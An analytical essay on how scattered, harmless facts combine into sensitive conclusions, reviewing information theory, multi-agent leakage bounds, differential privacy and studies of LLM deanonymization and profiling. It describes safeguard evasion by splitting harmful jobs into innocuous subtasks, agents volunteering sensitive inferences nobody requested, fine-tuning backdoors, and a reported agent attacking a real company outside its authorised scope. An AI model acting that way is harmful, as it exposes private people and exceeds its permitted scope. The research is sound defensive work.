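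One of Williams and Beer's examples can be illustrated by a secret visit to Ashby, Birley or Corwick, each equally likely. One document shows only whether the visit was to Ashby, and another only whether it was to Birley. Each document alone provides 0.918 bits of information about the town, while both together identify it, providing log₂ 3, or 1.585 bits. By their formula, the redundancy is 0.585 bits, because either document reduces the three towns to at most two. Each document also provides 0.333 bits that the other does not. The remaining 0.333 bits are synergy, since only someone with both documents can always tell whether the visit was to Corwick.

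Comparing the whole with the sum of its parts would miss this synergy. The documents carry 1.585 bits together, but their separate amounts add up to 1.837 bits, so the combination seems to reveal less than its parts. This happens because the sum counts the overlap twice, and the overlap is larger than the synergy.

Williams and Beer measure redundancy by taking the smaller of the amounts of information that the two sources provide about each possible outcome, then averaging over outcomes. The formula has had critics from early on, and *A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information* (2012) argued that it doesn't fully capture what redundancy means. If the target is the results of two independent coin tosses and each source is one of the tosses, each source provides one bit about every outcome, so the formula gives one bit of redundancy. But the two bits are about different coins, so neither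 toss repeats any information from the other.

With three or more sources, choosing a different formula does not remove the difficulty. In one known example, the three sources are two coins and their exclusive-or, and the target is all three values. The total is two bits, since any two values determine the third. But each value is available either from its own source or from the other two together, so the decomposition counts three separate bits. Lyu, Clark and Raviv (2026), in *Structural Impossibility of Antichain-Lattice Partial Information Decomposition*, use this example to introduce a stronger result. They construct two systems whose corresponding parts have the same sizes but whose totals differ, so no rule can recover the total from the parts. *Multivariate Partial Information Decomposition* (2025) contains a theorem with the same conclusion and attributes the overcounting to synergy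 that the sum counts more than once. *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition* (2025) proves that no measure can have three seemingly basic properties at once, one of which is that the parts are never negative.

The failure is in itemising how much each combination of documents reveals, not in synergy itself or in the mutual information between a secret and the whole set. An official with ten documents can ask how much they reveal together, but can't in general expect a table showing how many bits each pair and trio contributes. Even calculating the total requires a probability for every possible secret and every possible document, and outside invented examples these probabilities are mostly guesses.

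### The aggregation problem and the inference problem

In the 1980s, researchers designing databases for military users distinguished between two problems that the word "mosaic" covers. The *inference problem* arises when a user works out a protected fact from facts they are allowed to see. Narrowing, linking and synergy all lead to such inferences. The *aggregation problem* arises when a collection is more sensitive than any item in it, even if nobody deduces a new fact.

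A staff directory is the usual example of aggregation. An agency may give any caller one employee's telephone number but refuse to hand over the whole directory, which would reveal how large each department is and whom a foreign intelligence service might approach. The sensitivity grows with the number of entries and doesn't depend on any particular pair, so any few hundred entries would do about as much harm as any other few hundred.

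Aggregation and inference need different defences. An agency can limit aggregation by counting the entries each caller has received and stopping at a set number, without understanding what the entries mean. Two callers can get around this by pooling their entries, but the rule is easy to write down. To prevent inference, the agency has to know which facts lead to which conclusions. A limit of three documents per reader would be useless in the Eastmere case, where the lease and one other document may be enough to reach the conclusion. The compilation clause in US secrecy law reads more like a rule about inference, because it requires an official to name an additional relationship that the items reveal.

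Isolation protects fairly well against aggregation, since a worker who sees one page of a directory can't compile the whole. It protects against inference only if whoever divides the material keeps the right facts apart, which requires already understanding the inference.

### What the reader already knows

Auxiliary knowledge turns any of the three mechanisms into a problem that a document's author can't see. Suppose a company publishes its average salary. Most readers learn nothing from this about the managing director's pay, but a reader who knows that she earns exactly nine times the average can calculate it. Rewording the document wouldn't help, because the average is all that reader needs.

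The coins are an extreme case. The first coin carries zero bits about the secret for a reader who has seen nothing else, but one full bit for a reader who has seen the second coin. In information theory, this is written I(S; O) = 0 and I(S; O | K) = 1, where S is the secret, O is the first coin and K is the second. The two figures are equally correct because they describe different readers. Prior knowledge can also lower the leakage, since a reader who already knows the director's salary has nothing left to learn about it.

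An inspector who calls a document harmless is therefore guessing what its readers know. Some guarantees avoid this guess because they hold whatever a reader knows, but they cover only a limited amount.

### Whether a limit on each step limits the whole

A designer who can't anticipate every inference might instead limit how much each isolated step leaks, and expect the total leakage to be no more than the sum of those limits. This doesn't work if an observer sees the outputs of all the steps. One worker can report the first coin and another the second. Each output alone carries zero bits about the secret, so both workers meet even a limit of zero, but the observer still learns the secret by combining the outputs.

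In many systems an outsider sees only the final output. Asif and Amiri (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, study this case. Their system is a line of n agents. Agent i receives the previous agent's output, some task material Dᵢ and a secret Sᵢ of its own, such as a confidential policy, and produces an output Oᵢ. The designer ensures that each agent's output leaks at most eᵢ about that agent's own secret, so that I(Oᵢ; Sᵢ) ≤ eᵢ. An adversary then reads the last output, Oₙ, and tries to infer all the secrets. If the secrets are independent of one another, and later agents learn about earlier secrets only through the messages they receive, Asif and Amiri's theorem gives

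I(Oₙ; S₁, …, Sₙ) ≤ 2ⁿ⁻¹e₁ + 2ⁿ⁻²e₂ + … + 2eₙ₋₁ + eₙ

With n agents, the theorem multiplies agent i's limit by 2ⁿ⁻ⁱ, so the first agent's limit counts most and each extra agent roughly doubles the bound. For five agents with a limit of 0.1 bits each, the bound is 3.1 bits. Asif and Amiri call this an amplification effect and recommend especially strong controls on the early agents.

But 3.1 bits is an upper bound, so the actual leakage may be lower. A bound may be large because the system leaks a lot or because the proof overestimates the leakage.

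Here the proof is generous. Suppose that the task inputs D₁ to Dₙ are independent of one another and of all the secrets, and that any random choices the agents make are independent too. Three steps, which Asif and Amiri do not put together in this way, then lead to a smaller bound:

1. The chain rule for mutual information splits the total leakage in two. One part is what the last output reveals about the last agent's own secret, which is at most eₙ. The other is what it reveals about the earlier secrets to someone who already knows the last one.
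2. The data-processing inequality says that processing a message can't add information about its origin. The last agent learned of the earlier secrets only from Oₙ₋₁, so the second part is no greater than what Oₙ₋₁ reveals about them.
3. That is the original question again for a line with one agent fewer. Repeating the argument back to the first agent gives e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ.

For the five agents, this bound is 0.5 bits instead of 3.1. No general argcould give a smaller bound, because a line in which each agent appends one bit of its secret to the message leaks exactly the sum. The inequality in the second step already appears in a lemma in Asif and Amiri's appendix, but their proof applies the chain rule from the first agent onwards. It therefore counts the upstream leakage again at every later agent, which causes the doubling. The smaller bound weights every agent's limit equally.

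The assumption about the task inputs matters more than the size of the bound. Suppose the first agent's secret is a random bit S, and both agents see the same random bit D. The first agent outputs O₁ = S xor D, which reveals nothing about S without D. The second agent, which has no secret, outputs O₂ = O₁ xor D. Applying D twice cancels it, so O₂ = S. Both agents stay within a limit of zero, and either formula gives a total of zero, even though the final output is the secret.

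This example fits Asif and Amiri's verbal description of their assumption, because S affects the second agent only through O₁. But it violates their formal condition, which also requires that O₂ reveal nothing more about S to someone who knows O₁. The theorem therefore still holds, but only for systems in which later agents don't share material like D with earlier ones. The paper doesn't separately state that the task inputs must be independent, and a designer could easily miss this restriction.

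In real systems, agents that are meant to be isolated often have access to the same information. One agent may replace customers' names with codes from a company-wide list before passing on a report, and a later agent that has the same list for a legitimate reason may then restore the names. Agents in a pipeline often share the user's request or a reference document too, and copies of one model share everything they learned in training.

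Asif and Amiri also tested lines of two to five small language models from the Qwen and LLaMA families, on tasks that included medical examination questions and questions about company accounts. For LLaMA-7B on the medical questions, their measure of leakage rose from 0.49 with two agents to 1.05 with five, and the other models showed the same trend. They take this as support for the theorem, but they measured the average of what each agent leaks about its own secret. The theorem takes that average as given and bounds what the last output reveals about all the secrets. The results therefore aren't evidence that leakage doubles. They are still a useful warning, because agents in longer lines individually leaked more, even though the agents added in the longest lines included one whose job was to remove sensitive details.

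Their remedy, training the agents with a penalty for each agent's estimated leakage, was more successful. In the same medical test, it reduced the average from 0.49 to 0.06 with two agents and from 1.05 to 0.14 with five. An adversary that tried to guess the sensitive attributes from the agents' outputs was right 19% of the time instead of 58% with two agents, and 30% instead of 79% with five. The system's accuracy on ordinary questions also fell, from 95% to 89% with two agents and from 87% to 81% with five.

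The estimate comes from a neural network that searches for a statistical connection between output and secret, so a low figure may only mean that the network missed a connection a stronger adversary might find. The medical and financial tests also covered only technical secrets, such as representations of private prompts and internal routing states. An agent trained not to reveal its own prompt may still pass on a date that becomes revealing when combined with another agent's date.

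The evidence that early agents matter most is also weak. In one experiment, Asif and Amiri compared a line of agents with no penalties, one with penalties on only the early agents, and one with penalties on all of them. Protecting the early agents helped a good deal, and protecting all of them helped more. But the experiment did not include a line with only the late agents protected, so it can't show whether early leakage does more damage.

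### A guarantee that adds up

*Differential privacy* provides a limit that still holds when releases are combined. It adds random noise to the results of calculations on a table of records, usually one for each person. A release satisfies it with parameter ε (epsilon) if adding or removing any one person's record changes the probability of any given result by a factor of at most eᵋ, where e is about 2.718. With ε = 0.5, the factor is about 1.65.

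For example, a hospital publishing the number of patients with a certain illness can add noise from a bell-like distribution with a typical size of 1/ε, here 2. If the true number is 3,412, the published figure will still be useful because it will usually be off by only a few patients. But nobody can tell from it whether a particular patient is in the table, because the noise is about as large as any one person's effect on the count.

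Seeing the result can change an observer's odds that a certain person is in the table by at most a factor of 1.65. This limit holds whatever else the observer knows, including every other record in the table. It also holds for every possible result, so a system that published a full identity in one case out of 1,000 would violate it, although its average leakage would be only 0.02 bits.

The parameters of separate releases add up if each release uses fresh noise, so twenty releases with ε = 0.5 together satisfy the definition with ε = 10. This limit holds however an observer combines the releases, and even if later releases depend on the results of earlier ones, so synergy can't break it. In the example with the shared bit D, the first agent's output would fail the test, because someone who knew D could read S directly from it.

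The parameters of successive releases add up, and because the parameter is in the exponent, the limit on how far the odds can change grows exponentially. One release allows the odds to change by a factor of about 1.65, but twenty allow a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000. If an observer began with odds of 1 to 1,000 that a patient was in the table, the guarantee would allow them to end with odds of 22 to 1 in favour. The actual change might be far smaller, since this too is an upper bound, but the patient would have very little guaranteed protection. To keep the total at 0.5, the hospital would have to use a parameter of 0.025 for each of the twenty releases, which would raise the typical noise in each count from 2 patients to 40. That much noise hardly matters for an illness with thousands of patients, but it makes the count worthless for an illness with thirty.

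Even a small ε limits only what a reader can learn from the inclusion of one record. A reader who knows how the managing director's salary relates to the average can still estimate it, because a noisy average is almost as useful as an exact one and would be much the same without her record.

Many secrets also span several records. If the pipe company treated each of its four documents as a record and made one release with ε = 0.5, the protection for all four together would be four times weaker, with ε = 2 and a factor of about 7.4. This also assumes that the company wants to publish noisy totals. There is no natural way to add noise to a sentence such as "the presses arrive in July". A language model that summarises the lease gives no such guarantee unless its designers randomise its output by a calculated amount, and a summary noisy enough to hide the dates would be useless to anyone planning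 the installation.

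## What language models infer when they read many sources at once

Language models make it cheaper to find, read and connect scattered facts. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) spent between $1 and $4 per profile on an agent that tried to identify the writer, which might take a human investigator hours. The agent relied on clues that a skilled investigator would also have recognised, so its advantage was more in cost than in skill. Investigating most people used to cost more than it was worth, which protected them.

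A model also has a wider range of background knowledge than any one analyst, and an agent that lacks a piece can search for it. The pieces can therefore be combined in three ways. A model that receives all four of the pipe company's documents combines them *in context*. An agent that receives only the lease may combine it with other pieces *through search*, for instance by finding the hiring notice on a jobs website. A model may also have combined the pieces *during training*, and could then know about the factory without being given any of the documents. Isolation mainly affects the first. It prevents the second only if the isolated steps have no search tools, and it does not prevent the third.

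A model can give a correct answer without inferring it from the sources. Similarly, someone who guesses that a member of a programmers' forum is a man who works in software will usually be right without reading any of the member's posts. What a correct answer shows about inference therefore depends on how sure the model was, whether one of the sources already stated the conclusion, and how accurate a guess from *base rates* (how common each answer is in the population) would have been.

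There is fairly little research on these questions. Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position*, classified 1,322 papers on AI and privacy from leading conferences between 2016 and 2025. They found that 92% dealt with either models that leak their training data, often because they have memorised it (48.4%), or leaks of users' conversations, for example through a breach at the provider (43.6%). Only 5.8% covered the inference of personal attributes, 2.0% covered leaks by agents and through the context, and 0.2% (about three papers) covered the gathering of scattered public facts about a person. A language model sorted the papers and was right about 96% of a sample of 50. At that rate, about 50 of all the papers would be misplaced, which makes the smallest figure unreliable but can't explain so large an imbalance. According to Northeastern University's *The five crucial ways LLMs can endanger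 your privacy*, Li thinks the gathering of scattered facts may be the most dangerous of these threats, because it no longer takes technical skill.

### Personal attributes from ordinary posts

*Beyond Memorization* (Staab et al., 2023), an early study, tested whether language models could infer attributes such as location, income and sex from posts by real Reddit users. The best model's first guess was right about 85% of the time. In one example, the writer complains about waiting to make a hook turn and remembers watching *Twin Peaks* after school. The hook turn is a traffic manoeuvre associated with Melbourne, and the series dates the writer's school years to around 1990. The writer states neither the city nor the dates, and few people would know enough about both subjects to infer them.

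Some of the 85% could be guessed correctly, however. A coin toss gets a person's sex right half the time, and a few countries account for most users of an English-language site. The figure also covers separate attributes, which narrow down who a person might be but don't necessarily identify them.

Later researchers automated more of the work. Du and colleagues (2025) had four cooperating agents extract sensitive attributes from pseudonymous accounts and reported an accuracy of 85–92%. However, Lermen and colleagues point out that Du's team still searched by hand to link the attributes to a real identity.

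### Matching accounts without names

Lermen and colleagues automated this last part too. They took 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles, so the researchers knew who each user was. They removed names, links and other direct identifiers from a summary of each user's activity and gave it to an agent with web search. The agent named the right person in 226 cases (67%) and the wrong one in 25, and declined to guess in nearly all the others.

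A second test reversed the direction by giving the system a LinkedIn profile and asking it to find the same person among about 89,000 Hacker News users. When set cautiously enough that 99% of its answers were right (its *precision*), the system found 45.1% of the 987 people who could be found (its *recall*). A method adapted from older work on matching film ratings found 0.1%. Most of the gain came from using a model to weigh the evidence about shortlisted candidates, since a simpler search for similar profiles found only 4.4% at the same precision.

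Film discussions on Reddit give the clearest evidence that harmless pieces can be revealing when combined. One study split each user's activity between a general film forum and several smaller ones, reduced it to opinions about films, and tried to match the halves among 9,781 users. At 90% precision, it matched 3.1% of users who had mentioned one film in both places and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more. Hardly anyone would think of hiding these opinions, but together they narrow the set of possible matches.

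Each of these tests assumed that everyone had a match to find. Most anonymous accounts will have no match in a given set of candidates, and a system could name the wrong person for any of them. Suppose a system correctly identifies half the accounts that have a match and wrongly names someone for 1% of those that don't. If one account in 100 has a match, then in 10,000 accounts the system makes 50 correct identifications and 99 wrong ones.

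A system can reduce such errors by answering only when the evidence is very strong. Lermen and colleagues estimate that recall at 90% precision would still be at least 9% if only one account in 10,000 had a match. That estimate is shaky because it depends on an error rate of about one in a million, and the researchers tested only about 5,000 accounts without a match, far too few to measure a rate that low. In a million accounts, 100 would have a match and the system would name nine of them correctly, so 90% precision would allow only one wrong name among the other 999,900.

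The people in the Hacker News tests had openly linked their accounts, so they may have revealed more about themselves than someone who wants to stay anonymous would. The models may also have seen some of the posts in training, but they did better with more time to reason, which suggests that memory alone doesn't explain the results.

The most realistic test used interviews with 125 scientists about their use of AI, which Anthropic had published in partly redacted form. The scientists had been promised some privacy. The agent tried to identify 33 of them and named 11. The researchers judged nine of these names to be right, but they can't be certain because they had no answer key, which also makes this test the hardest to check.

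An earlier attack on the same interviews had recovered 6 of 24 identities. The attacker got past the model's safeguards by splitting the job into tasks that each looked harmless, which hid the job's purpose from the model but still let the attacker identify people.

### Profiles that exist in no single source

In *Profiling for Pennies*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave an agent called IcebergExplorer a person's name and main affiliation and had it find as much else about them as it could from public sources. They distinguished facts that a source states outright, facts that a single source implies, and "aggregated mosaic information", which can be inferred only by combining several sources.

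Thirty authors of computer science papers agreed to be profiled, and human reviewers checked every fact that the systems reported.

| Method | Facts per person | Accuracy | Time per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with ordinary web search | 7.6 | 71% | 13 seconds |
| IcebergExplorer with GPT-4o | 70.3 | 92% | 5 minutes |
| IcebergExplorer with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95.9 | 93% | 21 minutes |
| IcebergExplorer with GPT-4.1 | 100.7 | 79% | 14 minutes |
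| Human experts | 15.4 | 100% | 18 minutes |

Chen and colleagues advertise an accuracy above 90% within 10 minutes for less than $3, but they calculated the price for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which took about 21 minutes. GPT-4o was much faster but refused to profile 30% of the people. Even so, for a few dollars, an agent found several times as many facts as a human expert in a similar time or less.

The models also made more mistakes than the experts, who made none. A Gemini profile of 96 facts contains about seven false ones on average, and a GPT-4.1 profile about 21. These errors may not matter to a fraudster who wants a convincing opening for a phone call, but an employer who rejects an applicant because of one of them treats that applicant unjustly, which the average accuracy doesn't show.

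The facts came from search, not from the models' training. Without web access, DeepSeek V3 reported about three facts per person, none of them correct, and no other model exceeded 7% accuracy.

A second group of 30 volunteers, more varied in age and occupation, checked their own profiles. IcebergExplorer, this time with GPT-4.1, found about 68 facts per person, with 92% accuracy. The same model had scored 79% in the first group, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because both the judges and the people profiled were different.

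One volunteer's case is a full example of the mosaic effect. Their posts showed cafés near a workplace in one city, regular weekends in another, and meals at expensive restaurants in both. The agent inferred a weekly commute, the location of the family home and a rough level of wealth. No single source contained any of this, and the volunteer, who was shocked, confirmed it. The estimate of wealth relied partly on base rates, since people who often eat at expensive restaurants tend to have money.

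It is still one case that the researchers chose to describe. The accuracy figures pool all three kinds of fact, so a high score for the whole profile doesn't show how often its mosaics are right. Many of the facts concerned achievements and online accounts, which are fairly easy to look up.

The researchers also instructed the models to refuse tasks that invade someone's privacy, but this had almost no effect. The only refusals came from GPT-4o, which refused 6.88% of requests at the stage where it reasoned about the collected facts. The other stages involved ordinary tasks such as rating a search result or extracting facts from a page, so a single request gave little reason for refusal, as in the attack on the scientists' interviews.

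### Harmless tool results in one answer

In the cases so far, someone was trying to learn about a person. In *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More*, Qiao, Liu and colleagues (2025) examined whether an agent will reveal a sensitive conclusion that nobody requested. In their opening example, an employee asks an assistant to prepare an expense report for a manager. The assistant finds a restaurant charge, a matching lunch in the calendar, a contact card that describes the lunch guest as a recruiter for a competitor, and an earlier web search about whether non-compete agreements are valid. It combines these and mentions in the report that the employee may be looking for another job.

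Their benchmark, TOP-Bench, consists of 1,000 invented cases of this kind. Each meets three conditions: the conclusion is sensitive, no single tool result supports it, and two or more results together do. These conditions resemble synergy, except that language models judged whether the evidence was sufficient. The agent chooses from six tools and needs between two and five of them. Every result it needs contains something the task requires and one piece of the evidence for the sensitive conclusion. The agent therefore has to read every piece to do the task properly, but it doesn't have to mention the conclusion.

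Six models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, completed 98.0% of the tasks on average and revealed the secret in 88.6% of cases. Even the best of them, GPT-5.4, revealed it in 86.4%. The rate rose from 78.7% when two results were needed to 93.4% when five were. The test doesn't show whether the rate rose because the models are good at long chains of inference or because five results contain more clues than two.

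Two models had to determine whether an anonymised set of records matched an identity check, and both received the same tool results. GPT-5.4 reported that the records matched. Qwen3-32B also reported the match but added, though the task didn't require it, that a marker in the records referred to custody and a court outcome.

Leakage in answers fell slightly, from 89.4% to 81.4%, when four of the models could reason before answering. The written reasoning contained the secret in 82.4% of cases. In 11% of cases, the secret appeared in the reasoning but not in the answer, so someone who could read the reasoning would learn it even though a check of the final answer would find no leak.

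The most effective of three instructions asked the models to disclose only what the task required. It reduced leakage to 69.8% with reasoning on. Without reasoning, none of the three got it below 86%. The researchers also trained Qwen3-32B to prefer answers that completed the task without revealing the secret. On a separate set of 500 cases, this training reduced leakage from 78.4% to 64.8% of cases and hardly affected how many tasks the model completed.

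These rates don't predict how often real assistants leak. Qiao and colleagues built every case around a secret, and most expense reports don't contain one. The people are also invented, so a "correct" inference is one that matches what the designers planted. Human reviewers checked 30% of the cases and agreed about 90% of the time with the model that judged the answers. This makes the labels fairly trustworthy, but they still only measure whether an inference matches the planted answer.

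TOP-Bench lacks similar cases in which the suspicious conclusion is false. For example, the recruiter might be the employee's cousin, and the search about non-compete agreements might have been for a friend. An agent that always voiced the worst suspicion and an agent that inferred only what the evidence supported would both score as frequent leakers. The results are good evidence that models disclose such conclusions, but weaker evidence that the conclusions are sound.

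### Pieces that come together during training

In these tests, the pieces, or a model's notes on them, were in the model's context when it drew the conclusion. Treutlein and colleagues (2024) showed in *Connecting the Dots* that this isn't always necessary. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which means they trained the existing models further on new examples. In one experiment, each example gave only the distance between a familiar city and an unknown one identified by a code number. One distance places the unknown city somewhere on a circle, a second usually leaves two possible points, and a third determines which is correct. After this training, a model could state that the unknown city was Paris and answer further questions about it, with none of the distances in its context and without writing out any reasoning.

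Paris is an easy guess for an unnamed city, so the other experiments matter. After training on the results of individual coin tosses, a model could tell whether the coin was biased. After training on pairs of inputs and outputs, it could write down the function relating them, which is hard to do by guessing. These inferences were unreliable, especially in smaller models and for complicated patterns.

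Betley and colleagues (2025) later produced something closer to the mosaic effect in *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*. They fine-tuned a model on 90 personal details that fit Adolf Hitler, such as a fondness for Wagner. Each detail was harmless and none identified him alone, so someone checking the training examples one at a time would have found nothing to remove. The model still began to answer as Hitler.

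Limiting what an isolated step can see doesn't undo this kind of joining. But these experiments used small sets of examples that all pointed to one answer, whereas the facts about an ordinary person are a tiny part of the text that a model learns from. In *Profiling for Pennies*, the models without search failed, which suggests that search is the greater risk for most private individuals. Training may matter more for companies, places and technical subjects that many people have written about.

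### True pieces and a false picture

A mosaic can also lead to a false conclusion, which can harm the person it describes. Hu, He and colleagues (2026) studied how easily someone can cause this deliberately in *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*. They took 1,090 rumours about six events from Twitter. For each rumour, language models selected truthful fragments and arranged them into a series of posts that suggested the rumour without stating it as fact. Other models then read the posts, reported what they thought had happened, and decided whether the posts supported the rumour.

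Twelve of the 14 models accepted the rumours more than 65% of the time. In one example, posts about the 2015 attack on the magazine *Charlie Hebdo* placed the police officer Ahmed Merabet near the beginning of the story and later reported his death, and a model concluded that he was the first victim. The gunmen actually killed him as they fled, after shooting people inside the building. In another example, reports of a siege at a Sydney café included a count of 13 people, which a model took for the number of hostages, although there were 18.

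The models were often confident as well. In 56 of the 84 combinations of model and event, at least half the runs accepted the rumour after the model had reported a confidence of 0.8 or more. That confidence referred to the model's earlier account of events, not to the rumour itself. Acceptance also stayed above 50% when five separate runs voted, and when another model reviewed their reports together with the posts. The five runs all used the same posts, so their agreement added no new evidence.

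These rates apply to fragments that somebody chose and arranged to mislead. The arrangement mattered a great deal. For the *Charlie Hebdo* rumours, the acceptance rate was 77.0% with the full procedure and 26.8% with a simpler version in which one model wrote the posts from a single prompt. An agent collecting documents that nobody arranged to mislead it will probably go wrong less often, but it still can. Hu and colleagues cite an incident disclosed by Anthropic in which a Claude agent, during a security exercise, treated a real company as one of its authorised targets. The company's name resembled that of the fictional target, and its systems were accessible from the exercise network, but these facts did not establish that the company was part of the exercise.

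The researchers also built a monitor that looks for direct support for a claim in at least one post and warns the model if it finds none. The warnings raised the accuracy of four models' decisions by 5.6 to 29.0 percentage points. Most rumours in that test were claims about a single fact, such as a number or someone's identity, which one post could have confirmed. The monitor is less useful for a real mosaic, where even a correct conclusion may have no direct support in any single source. It would flag the new factory in Eastmere, for example, because none of the four documents mentions it.

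## The argument that isolated steps cannot reach a sensitive conclusion

The case for isolation starts from the idea that a model can't combine facts it never has in view together. This is nearly true by definition for a single call, but a divided system also includes the messages between calls and the people who read the results. Written out in full, the argument needs four premises:

1. Each step sees only its own fragment.
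2. No fragment is enough for the sensitive conclusion, even with what the model already knows from training.
3. What the steps pass on is too little for a later step to rebuild the whole.
4. Nobody outside the system joins the outputs.

If all four hold, nobody reaches the conclusion through the system. A designer can enforce limits on the information each step receives and passes on, but can only estimate what information a model retains from training and what outsiders will do with the system's outputs.

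### Testing the premises on the four documents

Suppose the pipe company gives one worker only the lease. The worker has just a fragment, unless the lease has an annex in which the operations director tells the landlord when the presses will arrive. People who work together quote and attach one another's documents, so a single file can contain much of the information that the division was meant to separate. The software can also undo the division if it creates a new worker by copying a conversation that includes the invoice. *APPA* (2026), a design for controlling what agents do with data they have read, makes each new branch of work inherit its parent's confidentiality labels. Otherwise, a branch could pass on the parent's confidential data without those labels.

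Whether a fragment is "enough" is a matter of degree. Suppose that of 100 manufacturers who lease a building of this size, 10 want a factory and 90 want a warehouse, and that landlords install a heavier electricity supply for 5 of the factories and 9 of the warehouses. A model that knew these rates and saw only a lease that mentions the heavier supply would put the chance of a factory at 5 in 14, or 36%. A competitor might not act on that estimate, but a journalist might make a phone call to check it. If the model had also read a local news report about the site during training, the lease could be enough for it to identify the factory. A company could test for this by showing the model each document separately and asking what the document suggests, but would have to repeat the test for every new model.

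The argument assumes that steps pass on too little to reveal the conclusion. This is false if they pass on summaries with towns and dates, but true, or nearly true, if they pass on only four sums of money. In *APPA*, the parent fixes the form of a branch's reply before the branch reads anything untrusted, so a worker allowed to reply only with an amount in pounds can't decide, after reading the lease, to return a paragraph about it. But even a short reply can reveal the secret. Picking one town out of 1,000 takes about 10 bits, picking a month takes 3.6, and distinguishing a factory from a warehouse takes 1, so about 15 bits could convey all of it. A sum of money can also reveal more when the later step has other material. If the fifth worker also has the company's budget, for example, the total of £1,135,200 may match a line called "Eastmere plant, first year".

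Outsiders can combine more than the final answers. If the isolated workers search the web for electricity tariffs in Eastmere, operators' wages in Eastmere and the floor strength that a moulding press needs, the search company receives all three queries. *MosaicLeaks* (2026) examines this kind of leak, in which an observer combines an agent's separate web queries. In *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (2025), the outsider is an agent that questions several others in turn and gets a true, seemingly harmless answer from each.

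### When someone asks for the sensitive answer

Suppose the manager asks, "Are we opening a factory in Eastmere?" and a divided system correctly answers yes. The manager now has the sensitive conclusion, no matter how the system split the documents. This is *requested synthesis*, in which someone asks a question that can be answered only by joining the pieces. In *unrequested synthesis*, the system joins the pieces as a by-product of another task, as in Qiao and colleagues' example of an expense report that mentioned an employee's possible job search.

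The main objection to the four-premise argument is that isolation can't keep a requested answer secret from the person who receives it. If yes and no are equally likely, a system that is always right reveals one bit, which is all there is to learn. A system that is right 90% of the time, whichever answer is true, reveals 0.53 bits. It would reveal nothing only if it were right half the time. These figures depend only on how often the final answer is right, so the number of workers and the size of their fragments don't change them.

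One of the premises must therefore be false for any divided system that reliably answers such a question. Either some step received enough information to work out the answer, or the system returned the pieces and the manager combined them, so isolation only changes where the answer is worked out.

A system might reach a conclusion that none of its parts knows. The philosopher John Searle argued that following rules isn't enough for understanding. He imagined an English speaker in a room who follows written rules for manipulating Chinese symbols and produces sensible replies without understanding Chinese. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* says of the same example that the room as a whole can understand Chinese even though the person inside doesn't. Yudkowsky was criticising Christiano's plan, which Ought had adopted. He understood it as a "Chinese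 Room Bureaucracy", in which people who each worked for a single day would pass messages to one another without any idea of the overall picture.

Yudkowsky questioned whether the workers' good intentions would carry over to the group. The person in Searle's room can't make the room order the food they like, because they don't know which symbols are about food. Yudkowsky also imagined a group that uses Hessian-free optimisation, a method for training neural networks that requires a real grasp of calculus. Workers who know only algebra could not tell whether the group was using the method for good or ill. Letting them depart from the rules wouldn't help, because they wouldn't know when to do so.

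This makes the objection more serious for secrecy. A model that might refuse a harmful request has no reason to refuse its harmless-looking parts, as in the attack on the scientists' interviews. Isolation can therefore remove a safeguard without preventing the sensitive conclusion. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) cites an attack that splits requests into subtasks that are harmless individually but together violate a security policy. The attack succeeded 71% of the time, though across only 14 business scenarios.

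Christiano agreed that well-meaning workers can jointly do something harmful, but replied that such harm comes from specific pressures within a system, such as a search for whatever scores best on a flawed measure. He hoped to start with weak workers free of such pressures, combine them in ways that added ability but no new pressures, and repeat the process.

Yudkowsky also doubted that the group would be very capable. He wasn't sure that people of below-average intelligence who each lived for one day would ever invent the wheel, however many there were. Christiano saw this as a disagreement about how far intellectual work can be divided, and hoped to resolve it with experiments on simple tasks. If Yudkowsky is right about this, isolation may protect secrets that take hard thinking to uncover, but it would also make useful work of the same difficulty impossible. Isolation would do little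 to protect the Eastmere secret, which takes only a few easy comparisons to uncover.

When someone requests a synthesis, the practical question is who may have the answer. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* formalizes this as whether a user whose agent has permission to read each of several resources also has permission to see r, the result of combining them with a function f. An administrator can't always decide this beforehand, because an agent may discover new resources as it works. The paper calls the problem unsolved in the general case.

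### What isolation can still prevent

The reply to the objection is that isolation can still block conclusions nobody asked for. When the manager wants only the total cost, a reasoner with the full context would see the towns and dates while adding up the figures, and might mention the new factory to be helpful. A worker who receives only four sums of money can't mention the factory but can still get the total right, because the total doesn't depend on the sensitive conclusion.

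But some unrequested conclusions are welcome. Nobody asked whether the electricity would be ready for the operators, and a system that passes on only sums of money will never reveal the problem. If someone requests that comparison, one worker can return the date when the supply will be ready and another the date when the operators start. An ordinary program can then report a gap of up to two months without mentioning the town or the presses. Isolation works well for comparisons that a designer has anticipated, but it can't block leaks from unanticipated ones without also blocking useful discoveries.

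Isolation can also keep any one step from acting on all the information. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a system with two models. The privileged model can use tools but never reads untrusted data, while the quarantined model reads the data but has no tools. If the quarantined model finds an email address in a document, an ordinary program stores the address under a label. The privileged model can then use the label to send an email without seeing the address.

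The arrangement is meant to stop *prompt injection*, in which instructions hidden in a document take control of the model that reads it. A hidden instruction in the lease could mislead the quarantined model, but that model could not send the company's files to anyone.

The same separation can protect confidential data. In *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026), an untrusted model in the cloud runs the agent but never receives classified content. It can have a separate, trusted model process that content, but the result appears only on the user's terminal. The manager could therefore ask about Eastmere and get an answer without the cloud model seeing it. The trusted model might well read all four documents at once, so this system controls who sees the conclusion but doesn't prevent the trusted model from reaching it.

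Keeping the acting model ignorant makes it less able to adapt. *Twin Agent* (2026) points out that in the strict version of such designs, the privileged model makes its plan before the untrusted material is read. It can't use what the documents reveal unless the designer allows it to revise the plan or receive limited feedback. Without either, a plan to renew the insurance on a warehouse would go ahead even if the lease showed that the building was going to be a factory.

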